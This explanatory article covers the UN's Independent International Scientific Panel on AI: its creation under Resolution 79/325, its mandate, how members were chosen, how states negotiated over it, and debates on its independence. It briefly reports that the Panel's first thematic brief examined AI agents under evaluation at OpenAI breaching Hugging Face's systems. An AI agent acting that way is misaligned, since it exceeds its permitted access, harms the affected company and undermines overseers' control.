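# The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and where states stand on it

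## What is the Panel, and how does it work?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a body of 40 experts who assess each year what research shows about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The United Nations General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, created it on 26 August 2025 through Resolution 79/325 and appointed its members in February 2026 for three years. They serve in their personal capacity, so none of them speaks for a government or an employer. The Panel writes for governments but may not tell them which policies to adopt. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting where governments and other parties discuss policy and the Panel presents its report. The Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and its first thematic brief, a shorter assessment of one issue, that September.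 Its first full annual report is due in 2027.

### Origins

The proposal for the Panel came from an earlier policy advisory group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened it in October 2023 for twelve months and asked it to recommend how to govern AI internationally. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and from government, business and civil society, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

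The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024) made an international scientific panel its first recommendation. The argument was mostly that governments struggle to get reliable information about AI. Research produces more information than officials can sort from hype, and the few companies that can pay for large laboratories hold much of the knowledge. In addition, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. A panel under the UN would give every government the same assessment.

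The Advisory Body considered older scientific bodies as models, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, but concluded that none suited AI well enough to copy. It outlined a panel of 30 to 50 members that would initially run for three to five years. The members would write an annual report, quarterly digests on areas where AI could advance the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030), and ad hoc reports on emerging issues. A steering committee would set the research agenda and review the output.

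Member states took up the idea almost at once. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future. In it, they decided to establish the Panel and start the Global Dialogue. They left the details of how each would function to further talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The Assembly adopted the outcome of those talks by consensus eleven months after the Compact.

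### The mandate

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the text of Resolution 79/325, gives the Panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Its mandate is therefore to assess what others have published, not to run experiments or test AI systems itself, so its work depends on the pace of scientific research. On 19 June, at the UN General Assembly's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Panel Co-Chair Yoshua Bengio warned delegates that studies take months or years, while companies deploy the technology without waiting for them. He said the report would not contain all the evidence governments wanted because some of it does not exist yet.

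The Panel's main product is one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can report, for example, that few AI governance instruments come with any measure of their real-world effect, but they cannot advise a government to adopt a particular one. Bengio defended the rule in June, arguing that countries bring their own values and preferences to the Global Dialogue and can debate policy there. If the Panel did the same, he said, it would quickly become politicized and find it harder to stick to the evidence.

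Member states approved fewer short papers than the Advisory Body had wanted. They dropped the quarterly digests and replaced the ad hoc reports with thematic briefs, which the Panel may issue "as it deems necessary". In June Maria Ressa, the other Co-Chair, listed the subjects under discussion for briefs: the environment, child safety, governance instruments, and AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The first brief, published on 21 September 2026, was on a different subject. According to the accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that summer. (An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision.) The Panel released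 an advance unedited version while world leaders were gathering in New York. Had it been limited to an annual report, it would have had to wait until 2027 to address the incident.

The Assembly restricted both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) applied this limit broadly in its preliminary report, excluding autonomous weapons and all other military applications, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it touches the military domain. Misuse of those technologies by non-state actors remains in scope. The Panel can therefore inform governments about a terrorist group's use of AI to plan a biological attack, but not about AI in another state's weapons programme. Because of this restriction, any overall assessment of AI risk by the Panel will leave out military risks.

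The Co-Chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear the views of member states. The June meeting was the first such exchange. Governments can question and complain at these meetings, but they do not edit the Panel's findings. At the IPCC, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Resolution 79/325 has no approval step, and according to the Panel's *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve the findings.

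The Panel's members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and may add up to three Vice-Chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest and commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. UN employees cannot serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

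The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists two members each from China, Germany and the United States, the most that cap allows, and 34 others from 34 different countries. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, together hold four of the 40 seats. Two universities, Princeton and ETH Zurich, have also reached the limit of two.

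### Choosing the members

The Advisory Body had suggested a mix of government nominees and self-nominated candidates. The Assembly chose an open call with published criteria and asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications, about 65 per seat, from over 140 countries.

According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three parts of the UN system then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies; the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies; and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance, with room for candidates from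 countries at different levels of technological development. In early February 2026, Guterres presented 40 candidates, 19 women and 21 men.

Member states formally had the final decision, as Conor Lennon noted at the time in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*. But the resolution called for a list of 40 names for 40 seats, so delegates could accept or refuse the names but had little choice between candidates. The candidates had been selected earlier, inside the UN system. The Assembly appointed all 40 that month in a recorded vote, over the objection of the United States.

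The members held their first meeting online on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as Co-Chairs. Bengio, of Canada, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Ressa, of the Philippines, is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Their election meets the rule that one Co-Chair come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Having a non-scientist as Co-Chair also fits the Panel's mandate, which covers the social impacts of AI as well as the technology.

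In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the Panel's first meeting that members had a few months to settle their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment in time for the first Global Dialogue in July. He said the Advisory Body's work had been "policy-oriented", while the Panel's was scientific.

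### Writing the first report

The members had just under four months between their first meeting and publication on 1 July. Most of what outsiders know about how they used that time comes from the Co-Chairs, who gave a favourable but detailed account of their own work to the governments that had commissioned it.

As Bengio told the UN General Assembly, the members divided the subject among seven working groups:

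- the science of AI, its advances and where it may be heading
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and chose the one where they could contribute most. To keep the seven groups coordinated, members agreed unanimously that they could all read any group's drafts and sit in on its meetings. A volunteer facilitator in each group kept it on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole Panel. Facilitators had no extra say over the text.

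Bengio describes the Panel's three-day meeting in Madrid in April as the turning point. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Spain offered to host the first in-person meeting when the Assembly appointed the members. The members used the meeting to agree on the report's structure and scope, with less than three months left. The meeting also led to a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. This group met weekly to make urgent editorial decisions and take on tasks that no working group was covering, and any member could join its meetings. By then most members were attending two or three meetings a week, and the Panel held more than 60 online meetings by the time it finished. Bengio asked governments to pay for further retreats.

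In Madrid the members also discussed what to do if one of them objected so strongly to a statement that it held up the whole report. They decided that each member would have time to read the complete text and then accept or reject it, and that the report would state any rejection at its end. No member could veto the majority's view. In the end, nobody rejected the text.

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may sound, because the members also attached a disclaimer that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. They took this wording almost verbatim from the Advisory Body's report. A member could therefore sign while disagreeing with particular findings, and readers cannot tell which ones. Bengio acknowledged that seeking consensus sometimes meant keeping to matters on which a sufficient majority agreed. Ressa told delegates that forty people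 who must agree build towards the centre, so they should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, the procedure makes the Panel more likely to understate a contested risk than to exaggerate it. The same would presumably be true of contested benefits, which Ressa did not mention.

The members had little time to seek views from outside the Panel. A mechanism for consulting other experts and stakeholders was still only a possibility in June, and the Panel describes the preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation.

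### The 2027 timetable

The Panel's FAQ had listed the July 2026 document as its first annual report. The members decided to call it preliminary instead, because in Bengio's view a text written that quickly could not be comprehensive, and they moved the first annual report to 2027. The preliminary report was the scientific starting point for the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The annual report is meant to inform the second Dialogue, scheduled for May 2027 in New York according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

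For each Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, separate from the Panel's own, who write a summary of the discussion. The New York meeting has a heavier agenda than the Geneva one because its Co-Chairs must also hold negotiations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". By November 2026 they were drawing up a roadmap for the months ahead, and *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, urged them to use the Panel's work as their guide.

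Whatever they agree goes into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, during the UN General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Under the last paragraph of Resolution 79/325, the Assembly "may" consider and decide at that review whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Panel's FAQ calls it a standing UN mechanism, and its members' terms run until early 2029, but governments could decide whether to continue it after only one full annual report. The Advisory Body had proposed leaving any extension to a review by the Secretary-General. Member states kept the decision for themselves and set no rule for what happens if they don't make one.

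## What do governments want from the Panel?

Most governments support the Panel, but for different reasons. Developing countries hope its work will help them gain access to AI, and many wanted a say in how it runs. European governments care most about the experts' independence. The United States let the Assembly create the Panel in August 2025 but voted against appointing its members less than six months later.

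### The 2025 negotiation

Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, began consulting member states in January 2025. Their first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), left the Panel's size open and suggested that a selection committee oversee nominations. It also included early warnings about fast-moving technology and original research on what countries lack among the Panel's tasks, but governments later dropped both.

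The first full draft of the resolution, dated 19 March, proposed a Panel with two tiers. The Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would have elected another 40 to contribute to it, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks.

Governments came closest to a direct role in the first revision, of 15 May. It proposed a single panel of 40 experts and a "Plenary on AI", an offshoot of the General Assembly in which governments would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. As CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) explains, the Plenary would also have elected half of the 20-person committee that appointed the experts, and the Secretary-General would have picked the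 other half.

The Plenary lasted 20 days. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records that the co-facilitators removed it on 4 June, along with the appointment committee, and added the word "non-prescriptive". The Secretary-General would now draw up a closed list of 40 names. The number 40 stayed fixed from then on, while other terms kept moving:

| | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 | Revision 4 (17 July) | Final text (26 August) |
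|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Nominations that get "due consideration" | From states and others | From states and others | None mentioned | From states |
| No more than two members per | No cap | Nationality | Affiliation | Nationality or affiliation |
| Meetings with the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
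| Non-military limit | Only in a description of the Global Digital Compact | On the resolution | On the resolution and on the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue | As in revision 4 |
| Planned result on AI governance | A chapter in the Compact's review | A separate resolution | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" |

The fourth revision was supposed to be the last. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, put it under silence procedure, which meant the text would stand as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. A delegation presumably did object, because the Assembly adopted a different text five weeks later.

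The changes between the UN General Assembly's fourth revision and the final text favoured governments that wanted a say in choosing the experts. The fourth revision did not mention state nominations or limit how many experts could share a nationality, so a country with many strong universities and companies could have filled a large share of the seats. The final text restored both provisions but left out the "other nominations" that the third revision had placed beside those of states.

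The drafts don't show which governments asked for what. The best account is *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, so this is one side's account. According to Oweke, the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the Panel.

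The sequence of drafts fits Oweke's account. Developing countries failed to keep a standing body of governments. The substitutes they got were weaker: consideration for their nominees, and up to two meetings a year at which they can question the Co-Chairs. Those who wanted to keep governments at a distance got a Panel that no government supervises. Developing countries did better on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need. The UN General Assembly's second revision only listed it among the topics for the Dialogue, but the third included a separate paragraph asking UN agencies to help.

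The two sides agreed on some things. Oweke reports wide support for protecting the Panel from large technology companies, which fund much of AI research. Governments were also wary of the UN itself, whose agencies compete for mandates and money, and did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the Panel's secretariat alone. The March draft named that office and two UN agencies as sources of support, but the June draft named none.

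Governments could not agree on detailed working rules for the Panel. In Oweke's view, they settled for a vague resolution out of political expediency and left the Panel to write its own procedures. Those that had wanted more control and those that had wanted none could both vote for the resolution, or at least not vote against it.

### From consensus to a recorded vote

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it would compromise on its core priorities. Its first priority was capacity-building, and it also wanted a real part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and a strong intergovernmental framework to sustain both bodies. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the place of non-governmental participants in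 the Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The same meeting summary records no US objection to the AI resolution. The United States could have demanded a vote and opposed the resolution, as it did that morning with a text on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet republics), casting the only vote against it. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that the US delegation asked the UN to ensure that women and girls, especially those from the global South, participate meaningfully.

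Iran took the opposite position from the Europeans, saying that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". Rahimi-Midani writes that others quietly shared this view. In its statement, China mentioned its proposal for a separate international organization for AI cooperation.

The consensus ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote in the Assembly on appointing the Panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the 193 member states do not appear in the count.

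The 72 states that did not vote are weak evidence of hidden opposition, because some of them belong to the Group of 77, which had just spoken in the Panel's favour. The Group has 134 members, and at least 15 of them did not vote, even if all 117 yes votes came from the Group. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

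Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". The United States urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century. Lovelace said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

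Much of this is an argument against UN regulation of AI, but the Panel has no power to regulate. The objection applies better to the Dialogue, or to rules that governments might later justify with the Panel's findings. Lovelace's other complaint, about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN chose the members, does concern the Panel. The United States could not have made this complaint in August 2025 because the selection had not started.

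Ukraine abstained for a narrower reason. It supported the Panel, and the EU also spoke on its behalf that day. But it had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, Russia's nominee. Ukraine's delegate said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest. Because there was a single vote on all 40 names, Ukraine could not oppose Neznamov alone. Mexico praised the balance of the list but also regretted that it was voted on as a whole.

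The UN's summary of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. Both countries belong to the Group of 77, and Uruguay, speaking for the group, had regretted the call for a vote.

The Panel's supporters were already asking for different things. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, called on the members to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence. The United Kingdom wanted the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. It argued that governments will only use reports from a panel they trust. China asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", and Iran said that developing countries must be heard and benefit from the Panel's guidance.

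### What states asked for in June

On 19 June 2026, 35 speakers for states and groups, none of them from the United States, expanded on these requests in statements to the Co-Chairs. The UN General Assembly's record is an automatic transcript, which is reliable enough for the substance of each statement but not always for its wording.

The sharpest disagreement was over advice. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked what concrete recommendations the Panel was considering on access to technology, and whether its report would include any that developing countries could act on. China also hoped for practical recommendations, and the Philippines suggested science-based recommendations written for developing countries. Bengio reminded them that the resolution they had all accepted rules out recommendations. The request is still understandable, because a government with few AI specialists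 may struggle to turn a survey of the evidence into a policy.

India belongs to the Group of 77 and endorsed its statement, but disagreed with it on this point. India asked for strict adherence to the mandate and warned against letting the Panel become a place for political negotiation or policy prescription. Switzerland also said that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's job. The EU and the United Kingdom accepted this limit but asked how the Panel would tell governments that its findings clearly call for action. Bengio left policy to the Global Dialogue, but suggested that governments weigh how much is at stake when the evidence is incomplete.

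Capacity-building came up more than any other subject, but speakers meant different things by it. For the Group of 77, it includes affordable finance, technology transfer, and access to data and infrastructure. Uganda said that developing countries lack the basic scientific equipment to evaluate advanced AI systems, and asked the Panel to look into ways of sharing the profits made from their data. Bangladesh worried about jobs in garments and outsourcing, and dependence on large technology companies. China called for more open-source AI and said the world did not want an AI "iron curtain". The United Kingdom also supported capacity-building, but emphasized scientific expertise, evaluation methods and shared tools "rather than infrastructure alone".

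The Panel can meet the British request more easily than the others. It can explain how to test a system, or document how few countries have the computing power to build one, but it has no money or technology to give. In their replies, the Co-Chairs did not address the Group's questions about finance, technology transfer or intellectual property, though the President of the General Assembly had said that they could answer some questions in writing.

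One development request falls clearly within the mandate. Indonesia said that research from developing countries is scarce and asked the Panel to work with researchers there and add regional case studies. The EU asked how the Panel would measure AI's effects in places with little data, and Uganda asked how it would use African datasets and expertise. Without such efforts, the Panel will know most about the countries that produce the most studies, because it only reviews existing research.

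States also differed on how much the Panel should say about danger. India wanted as much attention to benefits as to risks, and Morocco asked what AI does for development, "not just the ensuing risks". South Korea said that evidence, not fear, should drive governance, while France urged the experts not to be afraid to sound the alarm. Poland and Latvia asked which risks were the most urgent or the least appreciated. Russia asked what would keep humans in control of AI systems that help to build their successors. The Panel's first thematic brief was closer to Russia's question than to most of the others, though the Panel wrote it in response to an incident that summer.

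Nearly everyone praised the Panel's independence but saw different threats to it. France and Switzerland wanted it protected from interests of any kind. The EU asked how the Panel would keep its members' employers and other affiliated organizations out of its internal deliberations. Pakistan and Uganda were concerned about large technology companies. Russia wanted a politically neutral text and reminded the experts to stay out of military matters. The United Kingdom returned to its February request and asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how non-members had helped with the drafting.

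Some governments also still wanted control. The Arab Group insisted on each state's sovereign right to make its own AI policy and on consensus among member states in global governance. Egypt asked how the Panel would inform UN negotiations while preserving member states' central role in decisions. The Panel has no plenary through which governments could guide it, so these governments were defending their authority over what happens after it reports.

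### Geneva and after

The first Global Dialogue, in July, confirmed how much weight governments give to development. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first. Most of the others, who included companies, academics and civil society groups, put safety first.

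Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Dialogue's two Co-Chairs, gave a reason for the governments' ranking in an interview with Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*. Developing countries fear that AI is moving so fast that they may never catch up if they fall behind. Missing out on AI is the danger they worry about most, and a panel that wrote only about misuse and loss of control would leave it out.

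The United States came to Geneva despite having called the Dialogue an overreach in February. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. The decision to attend was more of a change than the position she presented, since Lovelace had also put American innovation first. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. The EU had earlier made the same argument for having a panel, and Viola repeated it in the hall where the Panel was presenting its first report.

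Tanner and colleagues do not describe any government that changed its policy because of the report, but they write that some participants in a closed discussion on 23 July said the report had given the UN a diagnosis that went beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract and the way forward unclear. The discussion was anonymous, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them spoke for a government.

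China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were meanwhile building their own groups. At a Shanghai conference later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. In June, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Governments do not treat these groups as alternatives to the Panel. Costa Rica, which had led the talks that created the Panel, joined Pax Silica in June, as did the EU and El Salvador, which was about to co-chair the Dialogue.

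The Security Council took up AI on 23 September, two days after the Panel published its first brief. The Panel can only partly help the Council, because the Council deals with international peace and security and governments have barred the Panel from studying military AI.

Guterres has gone further than governments did in 2025. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year", November 2026). His deadline falls after the second Dialogue, during the Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact. But in 2025 governments considered a separate resolution on AI governance, then a negotiated declaration, and finally committed only to consultations on "common understandings". A framework with independent oversight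 would require far more agreement than that, and Guterres will not be in office to negotiate it because his term ends on 31 December.

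## How independent is the Panel?

No government can edit the Panel's findings, which makes it freer from states than the IPCC. The UN does not review the findings either, though governments had not wanted the office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat to have that role. The Panel's independence from the AI industry is harder to judge. Members must declare their interests, but the July report did not include their declarations. Much of the Panel's independence depends on working rules that it has to write itself.

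### Governments

Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, says that any scientific body serving governments faces a dilemma. Its findings lose credibility if governments are too involved, but they may be irrelevant to governments that have no part in the work.

The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, known as IPBES, give governments a large formal role. Governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. This takes years, and Oweke writes that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. The Panel works very differently:

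| | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the procedures | A plenary of all member states | The Panel itself |
| Who approves the findings | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | The Panel's members |
| Time per assessment | Six to seven years | One year, with thematic briefs in between |
| Conflicts of interest | Confidential disclosure, which a standing committee reviews | Compulsory disclosure, with no individual declarations in the July report |

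Bengio defended this design at a press briefing on 1 July, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that truth gets distorted when it is mixed with preferences, as has happened to some extent in the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. People who had seen that process advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. A reporter objected that the IPCC had also begun by explaining the science, and that this had not worked. Bengio pointed to the Global Dialogue and added that scientists can campaign outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do.

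No government has approved anything the Panel wrote, so governments can disown its findings more easily than a summary they have approved line by line. Ressa told the same briefing that the report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it does not prescribe policy. The United States, however, had called the Panel an overreach before the Panel had written anything.

An Oxford proposal made during the negotiations would have kept some government approval without the IPCC's delays. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a council of 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report, and the council would approve it by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. Any council member could add a dissenting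 footnote, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 states.

Under this proposal, one hostile government could not have held up a report, but 27 governments together could have rewritten a scientific finding. The Group of 77 and China make up more than two-thirds of the UN's members, so if the council had mirrored the UN's membership, the bloc could have amended the text on its own whenever it was united. Western governments that opposed any channel for state influence would have been very unlikely to accept that.

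Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden doubt that the Panel has shown its independence from states (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They note that member states appoint its experts from the Secretary-General's list and that its reporting schedule follows a political calendar it does not control. They say it is unclear whether states filter the Panel's reports and whether it sets its own agenda.

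The resolution gives governments no power of approval, which answers the point about filtering. The Panel states in its disclaimer that it "exercised full discretion" over what went into the report, but it has less control over its agenda. The Assembly chose the broad subject, excluded military AI and tied the annual report to the Dialogue, though the Panel picks the topics of its briefs. The Panel also eased the time pressure by calling its July report preliminary.

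Members serve in a personal capacity, but some of them also work for or advise a state. According to the Panel's member list, Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Andrei Neznamov, whose post at a state-owned bank was one of Ukraine's reasons for abstaining in February, also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. The resolution excludes UN employees but not people with jobs like these. Morse and colleagues would have barred anyone currently employed by a government or company from the expert committee. That stricter rule would probably have disadvantaged countries where the few AI specialists also advise the government.

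### North and South

A panel dominated by one group of countries would not be meaningfully independent of governments. Ressa told the UN General Assembly in June that the global South is "very well represented" on the Panel. Whether the global South has a majority depends on how one counts.

Nineteen of the Panel's 40 members are nationals of countries in the Group of 77 and China. The other 21 include members from Mexico and Türkiye, which many people would place in the global South. Counting those two members as Southern would give the South a majority of 21 to 19. The bloc's 19 include members from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are richer than most of Europe.

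On either count, the Panel is split almost evenly between developed and developing countries, but developing countries still have a smaller share of its seats than of UN membership. The Group of 77 makes up about 69 percent of the UN's member states and has 48 percent of the Panel's seats. The European Union's 27 countries have ten seats, while Africa's 54 have eight.

Counting members by nationality also overstates how many work in the South. Seven of the 19 hold posts at universities in North America or Europe: Maria Ressa at Columbia, Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton, Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon, Alvitta Ottley at Washington University in St. Louis, Rita Orji at Dalhousie, Mennatallah El-Assady at ETH Zurich and Tegawendé Bissyandé at the University of Luxembourg. Some keep strong ties to home. Bissyandé, for example, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. But only about a dozen of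 the 19 face the same shortages of computing power and data as researchers in the South.

### Industry

Governments agreed more easily on keeping the Panel independent of large technology companies, but Oweke questions whether this is possible. He points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms, and that some of these firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

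The four are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. The list gives their nationalities as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. The cap of two members per nationality therefore does not limit how many people from American companies can join, and the cap on affiliations only stops a third person from the same company.

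Several other members have business interests. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer, Awa Bousso Dramé runs CoastGIS, and Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm. Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski have also co-founded companies. These firms are much smaller than Microsoft or Google, but they may also gain or lose from AI policy.

No member of the Panel has a veto, so four members cannot block a finding. They could still soften its wording, since any member can challenge it and the most contested findings take the most negotiation.

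There is also a good reason to include them. Morse and colleagues write that people in industry have "unparalleled information" about what AI systems can do and how they may fail. To draw on that knowledge, they proposed an industry advisory council and up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. The Panel has a smaller share of members from big technology firms, at one in ten. But those four members also approve the whole report, a role that Morse and colleagues reserved for experts without industry ties.

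The main safeguard is disclosure. According to the Panel's FAQ, members must declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Ressa told the Assembly that this duty is ongoing. She also described confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for the people who support the Panel, and strict limits on who can attend its meetings or see its documents. When members worry about undue influence, they raise it with one another.

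Outsiders have to take most of the Panel's independence on trust. Tucker and colleagues found that the July report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which they describe as a private fund with roots in technology wealth. They found no amounts, conditions, breakdown between money and in-kind support, or declarations of members' interests. They add that this is not evidence of capture. They have no obvious reason to want the Panel to fail, since one of them, Dignum, served on the Advisory Body that proposed it.

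Knowing the amounts would help in judging the Panel's independence, because the four names alone don't show whether the Omidyar money pays for a small part of its work or most of it. Spain's role is more visible because, besides giving support, it co-led the negotiations that created the Panel and hosted the Madrid meeting. This probably just reflects the government's enthusiasm, but publishing the terms of its support would settle the matter.

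Other scientific bodies vary in how much they publish about their members' interests. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, and that the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish itemized declarations, because the Panel itself warns about concentrated power in AI. The IPCC's example suggests that publication is a less basic need than having someone other than the member concerned check the declarations and act on them.

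Financial declarations would not cover every kind of interest. Tucker and colleagues argue that the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this mirrors the research of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want to know how the Panel ranked its topics. Four of the seven working groups dealt mainly with social and economic matters. Still, the question has some force because Ressa said in June that the Panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. Scientists often cite their own work, but a Co-Chair who helps judge a synthesis he led has an intellectual stake in it. A published method would let readers see how the Panel dealt with that.

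Mila, the Quebec AI research centre Bengio founded, announced that several members of its community contributed to the preliminary report. This may be proper, since the resolution lets the Panel consult outside experts informally. But it is relevant to the EU's concern about access for organizations affiliated with members, and to Britain's question about how panelists and non-panelists shared the drafting.

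The most serious public allegation came on 25 September, four days after the Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British outlet Byline Times, alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI giants it has assessed. The headline names OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which employs anyone on the member list. It also reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts", but that word can describe interests that members declared and managed as well as ones they hid, so the acknowledgement does not show that donors influenced a finding. The Co-Chairs' assurances from June do not answer the allegation, since they came three months earlier.

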